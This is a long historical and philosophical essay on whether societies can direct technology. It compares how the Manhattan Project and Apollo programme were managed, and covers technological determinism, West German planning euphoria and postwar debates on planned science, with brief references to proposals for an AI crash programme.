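# Can societies direct technology? The argument from the Manhattan and Apollo projects to advanced AI

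## What it means to control a technology

The Manhattan Project was the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, between 1942 and 1945. The Apollo programme landed two astronauts on the Moon in July 1969, eight years after President John F. Kennedy asked Congress for it. In both cases a government set a technical goal that nobody had reached, funded a very large research effort, and achieved the goal. Many officials and scientists reasoned that if a society can do this on purpose, it can presumably direct technology towards other ends too. Historians and philosophers of technology have argued ever since about whether that follows. The argument has returned with advanced AI, where some people want a government project on the Manhattan model and others want governments to slow the industry down.

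On 15 July 1969, before Apollo 11 launched, the civil rights leader Ralph Abernathy met NASA's administrator, Thomas Paine. Eric Niiler recounts for History.com that Abernathy praised the achievement and then demanded that the country do "for starving people" what it could do for space. Smithsonian Magazine's *While NASA Was Landing on the Moon* puts Apollo's cost at $25.4 billion in 1973 dollars and reports that Black newspapers such as the New York Amsterdam News wanted that kind of money spent on relieving poverty. The poet Gil Scott-Heron made the same complaint in his song "Whitey on the Moon", which the hip-hop scholar A.D. Carson notes came out not long after the landing.

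These are different arguments, though the same people often made both. The complaint about money requires only that Congress could have spent the sum on something else, which is plainly true. Abernathy's demand can also be read as a stronger claim about ability, that the kind of effort that reached the Moon would end hunger, and this claim needs its own evidence.

### Building, pace and use

"Control" covers at least three abilities, and much of the dispute comes from people who point to one and infer another.

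Control over building is the ability to reach a chosen technical goal. Apollo is the obvious example. Kennedy committed the country to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely "before this decade is out" (reprinted in ProQuest, 2019), and anyone could check whether NASA had done it.

Control over pace is the ability to decide whether a technology gets developed and how fast. Congress had this kind of control over supersonic airliners, but only within the United States. In March 1971 it ended the funding for an American one, and Boeing stopped work on it. Britain and France kept developing Concorde, which entered service in 1976.

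Control over use is the ability to decide what people do with a finished technology and to limit its effects. In 1972 the US Environmental Protection Agency banned most uses of the insecticide DDT, which American farmers had sprayed since the 1940s. The ban changed what farmers did from then on, but it could not remove the residues already in soil and wildlife.

A society can control the building, pace or use of a technology without controlling the other two, because each depends on a different set of people. Building takes one willing state or firm with enough money and skill. Controlling pace takes the cooperation of everyone else who could build the same thing, and controlling use takes the cooperation of everyone who ends up owning it. Even a spectacular success in building is therefore rather weak evidence of control over pace or use. Likewise, a harm that nobody foresaw, or a rival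 who would not stop, does not show that the original builders lacked control over what they built.

Apollo is a mixed case. According to ProQuest, Kennedy asked Vice President Lyndon Johnson to find a goal that would overshadow the Soviet space programme, and the options were a laboratory in space, a flight around the Moon and a landing on it. The administration chose freely among these but believed it had much less choice about whether to race.

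### Technological determinism

The main rival to the lesson drawn from the two projects is technological determinism, a family of views that combines two claims. *On the Role of Technology in Political Communication Research* (Dylko, 2013) describes its usual form, which holds that technology develops according to an inherent and inevitable logic and that this development is the major cause of social, political and economic change. *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner, 1980) describes much the same pair of claims as "naive technological determinism", in which technology develops from an internal dynamic alone and then moulds society to fit it.

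A person can hold either claim without the other. Someone might think that engineers were bound to discover nuclear fission and the chain reaction roughly when they did, but that governments still had a real choice about what to do next. Someone else might think that people choose their technologies quite freely but then have to live with the choice for a century, as with a city built around cars. The first claim, if true, would limit control over pace, while the second would mostly limit control over use.

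Both claims also come in degrees. In their hardest form, they hold that the next technology will arrive whatever anyone decides, and that society will adapt to it. In a softer form, they hold that technology pushes strongly in some direction, but laws, habits and interests affect which devices people adopt and what the devices then do. Hardly anyone now explicitly defends the hardest form. Dylko calls the two-part view sweeping and simplistic. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of scenarios for AI catastrophe, objects that determinists understate how institutions and interests help shape a technology's course, and so miss moments when people could have changed it. The paper does credit determinism with drawing attention to hard physical limits that political will cannot remove, such as the energy that AI systems need.

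The scale from hard to soft measures how strong a determinist view is, but not the reasons behind it. The most useful tool for distinguishing those reasons is a 1990 article by the political scientist Bruce Bimber on whether Karl Marx was a technological determinist, which separates three versions of determinism.

- **Norm-based.** People come to judge everything by efficiency and productivity, and stop asking ethical or political questions about what they build. Technology then seems to run by itself because nobody is exercising the judgement that would direct it.
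- **Law-like** (Bimber's word is "nomological"). The laws of nature and the present state of technology fix what comes next, and what comes next fixes how society changes. What people believe or want makes no difference.
- **Unintended consequences.** People do choose, and may choose carefully, but the effects of their technologies outrun what they could foresee or manage.

Bimber argued that only the law-like version should be called technological determinism. The norm-based version places the cause in culture, so it is not technological, and under the third version outcomes are unpredictable, which is close to the opposite of determined. He seems right about the word, but all three versions matter here because they leave societies different amounts of control. If the law-like version is true, a society cannot control pace, and a crash programme (a heavily funded effort to reach one technical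 goal by a deadline) can at most bring forward what was coming anyway. Under the norm-based version, a society could control pace but has stopped doing so, and it could start again. Under the unintended-consequences version, people may have full control over building, and even over pace, but they cannot manage what follows.

The three versions therefore need different evidence. A single clear case in which people refused a feasible, attractive technology, and kept refusing it, would seriously weaken the law-like version but barely affect the other two. A long list of harmful surprises supports only the third version.

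"Technological determinist" is mostly a label that critics apply to other people, and it can be a poor guide to what those people believed. *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology*, a survey, lists the French social theorist Jacques Ellul's 1954 book and Winner's 1977 book among the works that presuppose a determinist picture, which sociologists of technology have since called empirically inadequate. Yet Winner himself objected to the naive version of determinism in the 1980 essay.

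The belief that technology drives history can matter even when it is false. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a line from the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who say that technology may not drive history, but influential people believe that it does, and their belief "has real consequences". A minister who thinks a technology is inevitable will make little effort to stop it, and its arrival will then seem to confirm the belief.

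### Control optimism and the German planning debate

"Control optimism" is the belief that a society can deliberately set the goals, pace and uses of technology. It too is a label used by observers. Nobody founded a school of thought under that name, and the officials who held the belief mostly did not think of it as a theory.

Believing that societies can control technology is different from being optimistic about it. Young (1990) argued in the thesis *Mastery and Enslavement as Themes in Modern Discourses on Technology* that the split between optimists and pessimists is less basic than the split between those who write of mastering technology and those who write of being enslaved to it. People on either side of the first split can be on either side of the second. The motto of the 1933 World's Fair in Chicago, "Science Finds, Industry Applies, Man Conforms", was strongly determinist but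 meant as good news. The Austrian writer Robert Jungk rejected atomic weapons and distrusted the American faith in progress, but by the 1960s he was urging ordinary citizens to design their own future.

The closest parallel to control optimism comes from West Germany, where historians speak of *Planungseuphorie* (planning euphoria) and *Steuerungseuphorie* (steering euphoria). In the 1950s planning had a bad reputation because it suggested the command economy of East Germany. According to van Laak's *Planung, Planbarkeit und Planungseuphorie* (2010), that changed at the start of the 1960s. When government intervention seemed to end the country's first economic troubles in the middle of the decade, people took this as proof that planning worked and began to talk of the "programmability" of the future. By the early 1970s, people even in the Federal Chancellery were talking about a "government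 computer" that needed only the right data to prepare correct decisions.

Part of this confidence came from the American projects by way of big science, meaning research that needs large teams, costly facilities and usually state money. The physicist Alvin Weinberg, who directed the Oak Ridge laboratory, which began as part of the Manhattan Project, popularised the term in 1961. Big science worried him, and two months after Kennedy's speech he asked whether the money for manned space flight would do more good in research closer to human welfare. Big science is a wider category than the crash programme. CERN, the European physics laboratory, has had the teams, machines and state money since 1954, but no single product to deliver by a fixed date. Size alone therefore cannot explain why Apollo met its deadline.

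In *Zukünfte. Eine kurze Geschichte der Zukunftsforschung seit 1945*, Seefried (2017) traces a line from the Manhattan Project through American big science to think tanks such as the RAND Corporation, which the US Air Force founded. Researchers there developed forecasting and simulation methods, drawing on cybernetics, the study of communication and control in machines and living things. In a 1964 RAND survey, experts predicted central "information banks" by 1980 and, less accurately, crewed flights to Mars by 2000.

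West German researchers took the methods into government. The Centre Berlin for Futures Research opened in 1968 under Heinz Hermann Koelle, an aerospace engineer who had worked at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. The Centre offered models of traffic, cities, energy and education, and Seefried remarks that the method had come to matter more to it than the subject. One project was a simulation of Berlin that would warn officials whenever a social indicator crossed a threshold. Koelle thought that collecting complete data was mainly a question of effort. Another project, part of a contract worth two million marks, placed researchers in four federal ministries for three months to record how civil servants prepared decisions, so that an information system could make the process more rational.

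Neither project succeeded. The city model lost its funding in stages, in 1972 and 1974, while still a pilot. Civil servants resisted the other project, partly because a system that measured their room for manoeuvre might well reduce it, and the government turned to the consultants McKinsey instead. Unlike a rocket, an official under observation has a stake in whether the project succeeds. The goals were also harder to define than a Moon landing, because a mayor's policy statement does not break down neatly into variables. One institute's work for one government cannot show that such steering must fail, but it is an unusually direct transfer of the method from a space programme to social policy.

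The German terms are broader than control optimism because they concern the planning of a whole society, and "euphoria" is also a judgment the planners would not have accepted. Van Laak himself is more generous, describing planning as almost always wavering between overconfidence and anxious precaution. Many futures researchers wanted to steer precisely because they thought technical change was speeding up and getting out of hand.

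### Chronology, 1942 to 1980

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1942 | The US Army sets up the Manhattan Engineer District to build an atomic bomb. |
| 1945 | The United States tests a bomb in July and destroys Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August. |
| 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb. |
| 1954 | Ellul publishes *La Technique*, on technology as a force that escapes direction. |
| 1955 | The mathematician John von Neumann publishes "Can We Survive Technology?" |
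| 1957 | The Soviet Union launches Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, in October. |
| 1961 | The Soviet Union puts the first man in space in April. Kennedy proposes the Moon landing on 25 May. |
| 1968 | The Centre Berlin for Futures Research opens. |
| 1969 | Apollo 11 lands on the Moon on 20 July. |
| 1971 | Congress ends funding for the American supersonic airliner. |
| 1972 | *The Limits to Growth* appears. Congress creates an Office of Technology Assessment. |
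| 1973 | The first oil crisis begins. |
| 1977 | Winner publishes *Autonomous Technology*. |
| 1980 | David Collingridge publishes *The Social Control of Technology*, on why societies tend to act too late. |

The arguments against trying to direct technology are older than the loss of confidence that followed the 1969 Moon landing. Seefried finds West German faith in technology and prediction crumbling by about 1970, too early for the oil crisis to have been the first cause. But Ellul had already described technology as autonomous in 1954, and a year later von Neumann, who had worked on the bomb, warned that technology was outgrowing the states that had to govern it. Both wrote before Sputnik. Van Laak traces principled opposition to planning back much further, to a liberal reaction against mercantilist state intervention that began in the eighteenth century. In his account, thinkers such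 as Friedrich Hayek went on to equate planning with utopian ideology and totalitarian control from the 1930s, but such arguments mostly found an audience only after a long delay.

The belief that technology could be steered also persisted afterwards. Van Laak doubts that governments planned less once planning had gone out of fashion. Congress created its assessment office to inform decisions about technology before it spread, and did so in the same year that *The Limits to Growth* appeared. People held both views throughout the period, and the main change around 1970 was in which view received more attention. Ellul's book had by then been available in English for six years.

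## How the Manhattan and Apollo projects were directed

The way each project recovered from failures along the way is better evidence of control over building than the bomb and the landing, which people usually cite. Several times in both projects, part of the plan failed, and the people in charge changed course and still reached the goal. These repeated recoveries make the results hard to attribute to luck.

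### The bomb: Groves and his authority

No single decision created the bomb project, according to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), a history published by the US Department of Energy. Albert Einstein warned President Franklin Roosevelt in 1939 that a uranium bomb was conceivable, and the government made its first payment, $6,000, in February 1940. The pace picked up in July 1941, when a British committee code-named MAUD estimated that ten kilograms of the rare isotope uranium-235 would make a very powerful bomb, which existing aircraft could carry and which might be ready in about two years. That October, Roosevelt told Vannevar Bush, who ran the wartime research office, to find out whether a bomb was feasible and what it would cost, but not to start production without a further order. The order for full-scale plants came on 28 December 1942, and Gosling argues that earlier steps had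 made it inevitable by then.

The Army had taken over construction that summer. The first officer in charge, Colonel James Marshall, put off buying a site in Tennessee that the scientists wanted at once. On 17 September the Army gave the whole project to Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon. Within two days he had acted to obtain the site and secured a higher priority for scarce materials.

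Groves answered to a small committee with members from the Army, the Navy and Bush's office. He had money as long as the White House backed him, and because the project was secret he could make decisions "with little regard for normal peacetime political considerations", as Gosling puts it. In October 1942 he found the Chicago physicists arguing over the design of a reactor and gave them a week to settle it. He told them that wrong decisions were better than none, and that if no design stood out they should pursue more than one, because time mattered more than money.

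### Several routes to bomb material

A bomb needed either uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up less than one per cent of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest, so engineers had to separate it by its slightly lower weight. Reactors make plutonium from uranium-238, the common isotope. In May 1942 the project's scientific leaders had four candidate processes, three for separating uranium and one for making plutonium. They could not tell which would work, so they recommended pursuing all four.

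In November Groves and his committee dropped the centrifuge, whose parts kept failing from vibration in trial runs. They decided to take the other three processes straight to full scale without pilot plants, contrary to normal manufacturing practice. The electromagnetic method bent a beam of uranium atoms in a magnetic field, so that the lighter atoms landed in a different collector. Gaseous diffusion pushed uranium gas through a barrier with millions of tiny holes per square inch, which the lighter atoms passed through slightly more easily. The third process was plutonium production, and Groves told the chemical company DuPont to begin design and construction for it on 1 December, a day before Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction in a reactor.

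The haste led to expensive failures. When the electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, started up in late 1943, vacuum tanks leaked, welds failed and the magnet coils shorted out. Groves shut down the first unit in December, and the first four units did not run together until April 1944, four months late. The diffusion plant still had no usable barrier. By that summer the project was spending $100 million a month, and its leaders could not promise a bomb in time for the war.

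A method that Bush's advisers had passed over in 1940 and again in 1942 then helped to rescue the project. Philip Abelson, working for the Navy, had been separating uranium in tall heated pipes. In April 1944 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico, told Groves that Abelson's slightly enriched product might serve as feed for the electromagnetic plant. Groves gave a contractor ninety days to get a plant with 2,142 such columns running. By early 1945 Oak Ridge was running three methods together, and the output of the weaker ones fed the strongest. Nobody had planned this combination in 1942, and no single method had worked as intended.

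Plutonium production ran into a different unexpected problem. The first large reactor, at Hanford in Washington State, started on 27 September 1944 and began to lose power after about three hours. The cause was xenon-135, a fission product that absorbed neutrons faster than the reactor could supply them. DuPont's engineers had installed many extra fuel tubes, though some scientists had objected that this was excessively cautious, and by filling these tubes they could overcome the effect of the xenon. Groves's method therefore depended partly on a contractor that did not fully share his preference for speed.

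### The failure of the plutonium gun

Los Alamos opened in spring 1943, and its designers first planned to use a gun in both the uranium bomb and the plutonium bomb. The gun would fire one piece of the metal into another, so that together they exceeded the critical mass, the amount needed for a runaway chain reaction. The pieces have to meet quickly, because if stray neutrons start the reaction too early, the metal blows itself apart and releases very little energy. The designers called this predetonation.

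On 17 July 1944 Los Alamos stopped work on the plutonium gun because plutonium made in a reactor gave off too many neutrons. The longer plutonium-239 stays in a reactor, the more of it absorbs an extra neutron and becomes plutonium-240, which splits spontaneously and releases neutrons. No practicable gun could bring the plutonium together fast enough to keep these neutrons from starting the chain reaction too early. The chemist Glenn Seaborg had warned of the problem, and measurements on plutonium from a small reactor at Oak Ridge confirmed it in 1944, before Hanford had produced any. DuPont had pressed for that small reactor when others wanted to skip the pilot stage, so the laboratory learned of the problem months earlier than it otherwise would have.

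The alternative was implosion, in which explosives around a ball of plutonium squeeze it from all sides at once. Compression is much faster than a gun, but the shock wave has to be almost perfectly symmetrical. Seth Neddermeyer began testing the idea in 1943. The work had low priority and poor results until late that year, when von Neumann showed why higher speeds should make it work. In July 1944 it still seemed unlikely to succeed.

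Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around implosion within weeks. One new division, under Robert Bacher, would experiment with implosion and design the bomb, and another, under George Kistiakowsky, would make the explosive charges. Plutonium was also a problem. OSTI, the Energy Department's scientific information office, describes it as extremely toxic and as existing in different states at different temperatures. The metallurgists learned to shape it just before large amounts began to arrive in May 1945.

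On 7 August 1944 Groves gave the Army's chief of staff a new timetable, which promised a uranium gun bomb by 1 August 1945 and, if experiments went well, implosion bombs in the second quarter of that year. The laboratory had the uranium bomb ready on 31 July. It tested the plutonium implosion bomb in New Mexico on 16 July, about two weeks after the second quarter ended. The forecast was remarkably accurate given that half the design programme had collapsed three weeks before Groves made it, and it may be the best evidence that the project was under control as an engineering effort.

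The Manhattan Project's budget was not under control in the same way. By 1946 the project had cost $2.2 billion, roughly fifteen times the original estimate of about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, according to *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, a comparison written for Congress (Stine 2009). Employment peaked in mid-1944 at between 125,000 and 130,000 people, most of them construction workers. Many employees learned from the radio what they had been making.

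### The Moon: choosing a goal and a route

Kennedy's advisers chose a Moon landing partly because the Soviet Union had bigger rockets in 1961 and would probably win a race to any nearer goal, such as a small space station. Wernher von Braun, who led NASA's rocket centre in Huntsville, Alabama, told Vice President Johnson that a landing would need a rocket about ten times as powerful as anything the Soviets had. Both countries would therefore have to start nearly from scratch. When Kennedy spoke to Congress on 25 May, NASA had only fifteen minutes of experience with human spaceflight and had not decided how to get to the Moon.

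NASA had three options for reaching the Moon. A single enormous rocket could fly straight to the surface and back. Several smaller rockets could meet in Earth orbit and assemble a ship there. Or one rocket could send a mother ship into orbit around the Moon, and a small lander would go down from it and return. This last plan, called lunar-orbit rendezvous, saved a lot of weight because the fuel and heat shield for the trip home never had to land. But it required two spacecraft to meet 240,000 miles from any help, when nobody had yet done that even in Earth orbit.

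John Houbolt, an engineer at NASA's Langley centre, argued for lunar-orbit rendezvous for more than a year, and in November 1961 he went over his superiors' heads to do so. Von Braun had favoured assembly in Earth orbit, but in June 1962 he surprised his own staff by backing Houbolt's plan, largely because it offered the best chance of meeting the deadline. NASA announced the choice in July. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, kept objecting into the autumn, but NASA went ahead.

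The two projects handled uncertainty in nearly opposite ways. Groves paid for several routes because he could not tell which would work. NASA chose a single route fourteen months after Kennedy's speech, before anyone had tried the manoeuvre it depended on. It then used the two-man Gemini flights of 1965 and 1966 to test whether astronauts could do the manoeuvre, and they could. Running three Moon programmes side by side would have been ruinous, and engineers understood the physics of orbits well enough to compare the routes on paper. The 1942 committee could not compare its separation plants that way.

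Kennedy also held NASA to the goal of a Moon landing. In a taped meeting in November 1962, NASA's administrator, James Webb, argued for American pre-eminence in space generally. Kennedy replied that the landing was the top priority and that he was not that interested in space otherwise.

### Managing Apollo

By 1963 the Apollo schedule was slipping. George Mueller, an engineer from the missile industry, took over human spaceflight at NASA headquarters that September, and an internal review put the odds of a Moon landing by the end of 1969 at about one in ten. Von Braun's team had planned to test the Saturn V rocket one stage at a time, starting with a live first stage under dummy upper stages and adding each live stage only after the one below had worked. Mueller ordered "all-up" testing instead, with every stage live and a real spacecraft on top from the first launch. He reasoned that testing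 a single stage uses up a rocket and several months without showing how the stages behave together.

The Huntsville engineers thought all-up testing was reckless but could not show that their own plan would meet the deadline. The first Saturn V flew in November 1967 and worked almost perfectly. The second, in April 1968, shook violently, lost two engines and failed to restart its third stage. Engineers traced the faults and tested the fixes on the ground, and the third Saturn V took three men around the Moon that December. All-up testing saved time by combining steps that engineers normally keep separate, as Groves had done by skipping pilot plants at Oak Ridge. But Mueller, unlike Groves, had each stage fired on a test stand before it flew.

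Mueller brought in Samuel Phillips, an Air Force general who had managed the Minuteman missile, to run the programme. Phillips's main tool was configuration control. Engineers wrote down an agreed specification for every part, and then nobody could change a part without approval from a board, which first had to know how the change would affect weight, cost, schedule and neighbouring parts. The rule mattered because thousands of firms were building pieces of one machine, and a sensible improvement to one piece could ruin another without anyone noticing. Systems engineering, the wider discipline, meant treating the rocket, spacecraft, ground stations and crew as a single design and assigning people to the connections between them. Apollo borrowed much of this from missile work, including PERT, a method of charting which tasks hold up others.

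The system did not prevent the worst failure of the programme. In late 1965 Phillips had reviewed North American Aviation, which built the command module, and severely criticised its management and workmanship. On 27 January 1967 a fire killed Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee in that spacecraft during a rehearsal on the launch pad. The cabin held pure oxygen at slightly above atmospheric pressure and much flammable material, and the inner hatch opened inwards, so the fire's pressure held it shut. Investigators never identified the spark for certain. NASA had used pure oxygen in its earlier spacecraft without a fire and had come to regard it as safe. Its managers kept to the schedule despite this known hazard and Phillips's warning about the contractor.

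No crew flew again until October 1968. Engineers fitted a hatch that opened outwards in seconds, removed or replaced flammable materials, and added nitrogen to the cabin air on the launch pad. George Low took over the spacecraft programme and chaired its change board himself. Between June 1967 and July 1969 the board met 90 times, considered 1,697 changes and approved 1,341. When the lunar lander fell behind schedule in August 1968, Low proposed sending the next crew around the Moon without it, which kept a 1969 landing possible.

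Estimates of Apollo's cost differ because people count different things. Stine uses a NASA total of $19.4 billion for 1960 to 1973, including $6.4 billion for the Saturn V, and notes that the other figure, $25.4 billion, is given without explaining what it includes. Webb had reportedly doubled his engineers' early estimate before passing on a figure of about $20 billion, which is one reason Apollo seems to have kept to its budget so much better than the Manhattan Project.

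### The two projects compared

The money and budget shares in this table are Stine's.

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo programme |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A usable atomic bomb in time for the war | A man on the Moon and safely back before 1970 |
| Test of success | A nuclear explosion, 16 July 1945 | Apollo 11's landing on 20 July 1969 and its return four days later |
| Prior science | Fission known since December 1938; no chain reaction until December 1942 | Physics of orbits long settled; large rockets in use since the 1940s |
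| Secrecy | Classified and military | Public and civilian |
| Cost | $2.2 billion ($22 billion in 2008 dollars) | $19.4 billion ($98 billion in 2008 dollars) |
| Share of GDP, peak year | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Share of federal spending, peak year | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| Peak workforce | About 125,000 to 130,000 | About 400,000, counting all NASA work |
| Time | Two years and ten months from Groves's appointment to the test | Eight years and two months from Kennedy's speech to the landing |

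Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, write that each programme took about 0.4 per cent of GDP annually, but in Stine's table that is the share in the peak year alone. Averaged over its fourteen budget years, Apollo took less than half that share. Stine also dates the Manhattan peak to 1946, which is hard to reconcile with spending of $100 million a month in mid-1944. The percentages better fit the last year of the war, when federal spending was much higher. The figure of over 4 per cent of federal spending often quoted for Apollo covers everything NASA did.

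### Conditions the projects shared

Both projects had goals narrow enough to settle arguments. Groves could tell physicists to drop an interesting line of research because it would not help build a bomb, and von Braun could give up his own plan because another was likelier to meet the deadline. Success was also easy for outsiders to recognize, as it was when the bomb was tested in the desert. Such a goal directs effort very well, but people can pursue it without deciding whether the result is worth having. By August 1944, Groves expected that Germany might surrender before any bomb was ready, which would make Japan the target. The work still sped up, and other people would decide separately what to do with the bomb.

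The federal government paid for nearly all of both projects and was also the customer, so neither had to make something that private buyers would pay for. Stine treats this as one of the main features the two projects share, and it explains how Groves could spend hundreds of millions of dollars on processes that might fail. However, congressional leaders gave the War Department something close to a blank cheque in February 1944 while knowing almost nothing about the project, whereas NASA had to win its budget in public every year. Secrecy helped Groves, but Apollo is good evidence that a crash programme can succeed without it. Openness did leave NASA politically exposed. Its funding peaked in 1966, and the government cancelled the last three planned landings in 1970, once the race was over.

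There is more disagreement about how much of the science was already in place. Martin and Halina, in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, argue that the hard scientific work was over by 1942 and that the project needed very little new nuclear physics. They use this to question plans for a similar effort on AI. The same claim about Apollo would be nearly uncontroversial, since the programme needed no new laws of motion, only more powerful and reliable machines than any before.

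The official histories support only part of the claim about the bomb. Physicists knew the principles before the project began, including the neutron, fission and the idea of a chain reaction, and the MAUD committee could do the calculations for a bomb on paper. But *Technical Review to August 1944*, a chapter of Los Alamos's own technical history, records that in April 1943 there was still no absolute experimental confirmation that a bomb was feasible. Nobody had measured how many neutrons fast fission releases, and the time between fissions might have been too long for an efficient explosion. The chapter calls this extremely unlikely, but the laboratory still had to check. According to Gosling, physicists also did not yet know whether plutonium gave off the extra neutrons that a chain reaction needs.

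Estimates of how much material a bomb would need also kept changing. In 1942 Oppenheimer's group doubled the figure of six months earlier, and in July 1943 he warned that a bomb would need three times more than earlier estimates had indicated. The two worst shocks of 1944, plutonium-240 and xenon, came from nuclear physics that nobody had fully accounted for when construction began. Martin and Halina are right that the project did not have to discover why a bomb should work, but it did have to learn a good deal about whether this particular bomb would, and some of the answers came after it had built the factories. "Known basic science" is a fair description of the condition only if it allows for surprises that large.

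Fear of a rival drove both projects, and the fear mattered more than the rival's progress. The Germans were little nearer a bomb at the end of the war than at the beginning, as Gosling notes, but the Allies only began to learn this in 1944. The Soviet lunar programme was real, though the Soviet government did not formally commit to a landing until August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy committed the United States to one.

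Two successes cannot show which of these conditions were necessary, but the failed efforts offer some evidence. Britain in 1941 had the same physics, the same goal and a much closer enemy, but it lacked the money and industry to build the plants while fighting for survival, so its scientists joined the American project. Germany had excellent physicists, but its government never managed a coherent strategy. The Soviet Moon programme is the closest to a controlled comparison because it had a clear goal, a feared rival, able rocket engineers and state funding. But its leaders started late and split the money between competing design bureaus. They also tested all the stages of their N1 rocket together from the first flight, as Mueller had done with the Saturn V, but they never fired the complete thirty-engine first stage on the ground, and all four launches failed.

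## Whether the method would work for other goals

Groves and NASA each had a narrow goal, public money and a feared rival. People who wanted to use the same methods on disease, cities or poverty were in effect claiming that the methods would still work without some of those conditions. Several of these optimists had run the wartime and space programmes themselves. Vannevar Bush claimed much less for the methods than later optimists did.

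### What the optimists claimed

In November 1944 Roosevelt asked Bush how the country could use the experience of the wartime research office to improve health, create jobs and raise living standards. Roosevelt saw no reason why the office's lessons should not apply in peacetime. Bush replied to President Truman in July 1945 with *Science—the Endless Frontier*. He agreed that many of the lessons would be useful, but warned against applying wartime methods to "the very different conditions of peace" (Bush 1945).

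Bush wanted the government to pay for basic research, meaning research without an immediate practical aim, and to let scientists choose their topics. He wrote that progress comes from "the free play of free intellects, working on subjects of their own choice". A new agency would give universities steady funds and answer to the President and Congress, but it would run no laboratories. According to Carnegie Science, he also wanted to shield the money from political and military interference. Congress and the Truman administration argued over the plan for years before the National Science Foundation was founded in 1950.

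Bush therefore wanted the government to decide how much science the country did and how many scientists it trained, but not what they looked for. He made an exception for development, the stage between a discovery and a usable product. He credited government coordination with getting penicillin from the laboratory to mass production in a fraction of the usual time. But he noted that officials had not told any institution how to do its work, and that wartime medicine had drawn on a large backlog of earlier basic research.

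By the 1960s the claims were much broader. Weinberg (1966), in *Will Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, wrote that one of the main lessons of the war and the years after it was that "large-scale, organized research can solve the most difficult technological problems". He wanted to apply this lesson to social problems through what he called technological fixes, which get round a problem by changing the equipment people use instead of their behaviour. Johnston (2018), in *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix*, dates the term to 1965.

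Weinberg (1966) set out this reasoning most fully in a magazine article, *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* He argued that a social problem exists because many people each act in a harmful way, so solving it means persuading all of them to act differently. A technological problem, he wrote, takes far fewer decisions to solve. His example was the Manhattan Project, which was relatively simple to set up once Roosevelt had decided to pursue atomic energy. Weinberg therefore urged the government to put its laboratories, contractors and engineering schools to work on social problems. Johnston (2018), in *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All*, sees a hint in Weinberg's argument that engineers might eventually replace social scientists and perhaps even lawmakers, but Weinberg conceded that technology "will never replace social engineering".

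James Webb based his version of the argument on management. He told a congress of city officials in December 1966 that the scientists and engineers of the space programme "are not burned up between here and the moon" and would be better equipped for other problems. An excerpt from the speech accompanies Paine (1969), *Space-Age Management and City Administration*. Webb's main lesson for the cities was quick feedback. Equipment for monitoring astronauts, for example, already let a few hospitals see at once whether an emergency treatment was working. His book *Space Age Management* (1969), based on lectures at Columbia University, extended the argument to large public undertakings. According to Needell (2017), in *James E. Webb, Technocracy, and the New Deal Roots*, the moon landing made this faith more credible, but such "technocratic optimism" had declined steeply by the 1980s.

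Systems analysis was the tool that officials tried to transfer to civilian goals. An analyst states an objective, lists the ways of reaching it, estimates the cost and benefit of each, and recommends the best. RAND developed the method for the Air Force, and Robert McNamara made it central to Pentagon budgeting after 1961. In 1965 President Johnson told civilian agencies to budget the same way. The Office of Economic Opportunity, which ran his War on Poverty, hired analysts from RAND. Its director, Sargent Shriver, said the country could end poverty by 1976. Vice President Hubert Humphrey said in 1968 that the techniques for reaching the Moon were exactly the ones needed to clean up the cities.

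### Whether anyone can plan discovery

The debate over planned science predates the atomic bomb. In *The Social Function of Science* (1939), the British crystallographer J. D. Bernal, a Marxist, argued that Britain spent far too little on research and wasted much of that money, because laboratories duplicated work and nobody matched research to human needs. He wanted scientists to draw up flexible plans, and he pointed to the Soviet Union as a state that organised science for social ends. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi opposed him for years, and published the best-known version of his own argument in "The Republic of Science" (1962).

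Polanyi asked how a group of helpers could finish a giant jigsaw puzzle fastest. Sharing the pieces out equally would fail, because few pieces in any one share would fit together. Giving each helper a separate full set would be no faster than using one person. The helpers do best when they all work on one puzzle in sight of each other, since each piece that someone places shows the others what they can try next. A director who assigned every move would limit the group to the moves that one person could see. Polanyi thought that scientists coordinate in the same way, by publishing results and judging work in fields close to their own. He concluded that an authority can kill or mutilate the advance of science but cannot shape it.

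The Soviet record supports him in biology but not in engineering. In 1948 the Soviet authorities suppressed genetics in favour of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected it and promised better harvests. Soviet biology suffered for decades. The same government exploded an atomic bomb in 1949, with some help from spies, and launched Sputnik in 1957. Its bomb and rocket designers knew what the finished machine had to do. A failed test would have exposed a bad decision quickly, whereas Lysenko could blame a poor harvest on the weather or saboteurs.

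The American "war on cancer" is a fairer test, because it applied a crash programme to a question scientists had not yet answered. In January 1971 President Richard Nixon called for the kind of concentrated effort that had split the atom and taken man to the Moon. Congress passed the National Cancer Act that December, and spending rose sharply. The American death rate from cancer, adjusted for age, still kept rising until 1991. It has since fallen by about a third, and much of that fall came from people smoking less. Vannevar Bush had predicted in 1945 that progress against cancer and similar diseases would probably come from discoveries in unrelated subjects. One of the most important such discoveries, in 1976, was that a cancer-causing gene in a chicken virus came from a normal gene in chickens' own cells.

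Still, Polanyi's conclusion is too strong. Money shapes science even when nobody dictates experiments. *The Western European Left and the First Moon Landing* (Costa, 2022) reports the view of Robert Jungk, one of the harshest critics of the space programme, that whoever pays for research can make one field flourish overnight and stifle another. Bernal would have agreed, and asked only that the funders choose better. The optimists can also appeal to Bush's distinction between discovery and development. In 2020 the US government backed several Covid-19 vaccines at once and paid for manufacturing before the trials had finished, much as Groves had built plants for three processes. Regulators authorised the first vaccines within a year of the virus's identification, but those vaccines relied on decades of research that nobody had planned with this virus in mind.

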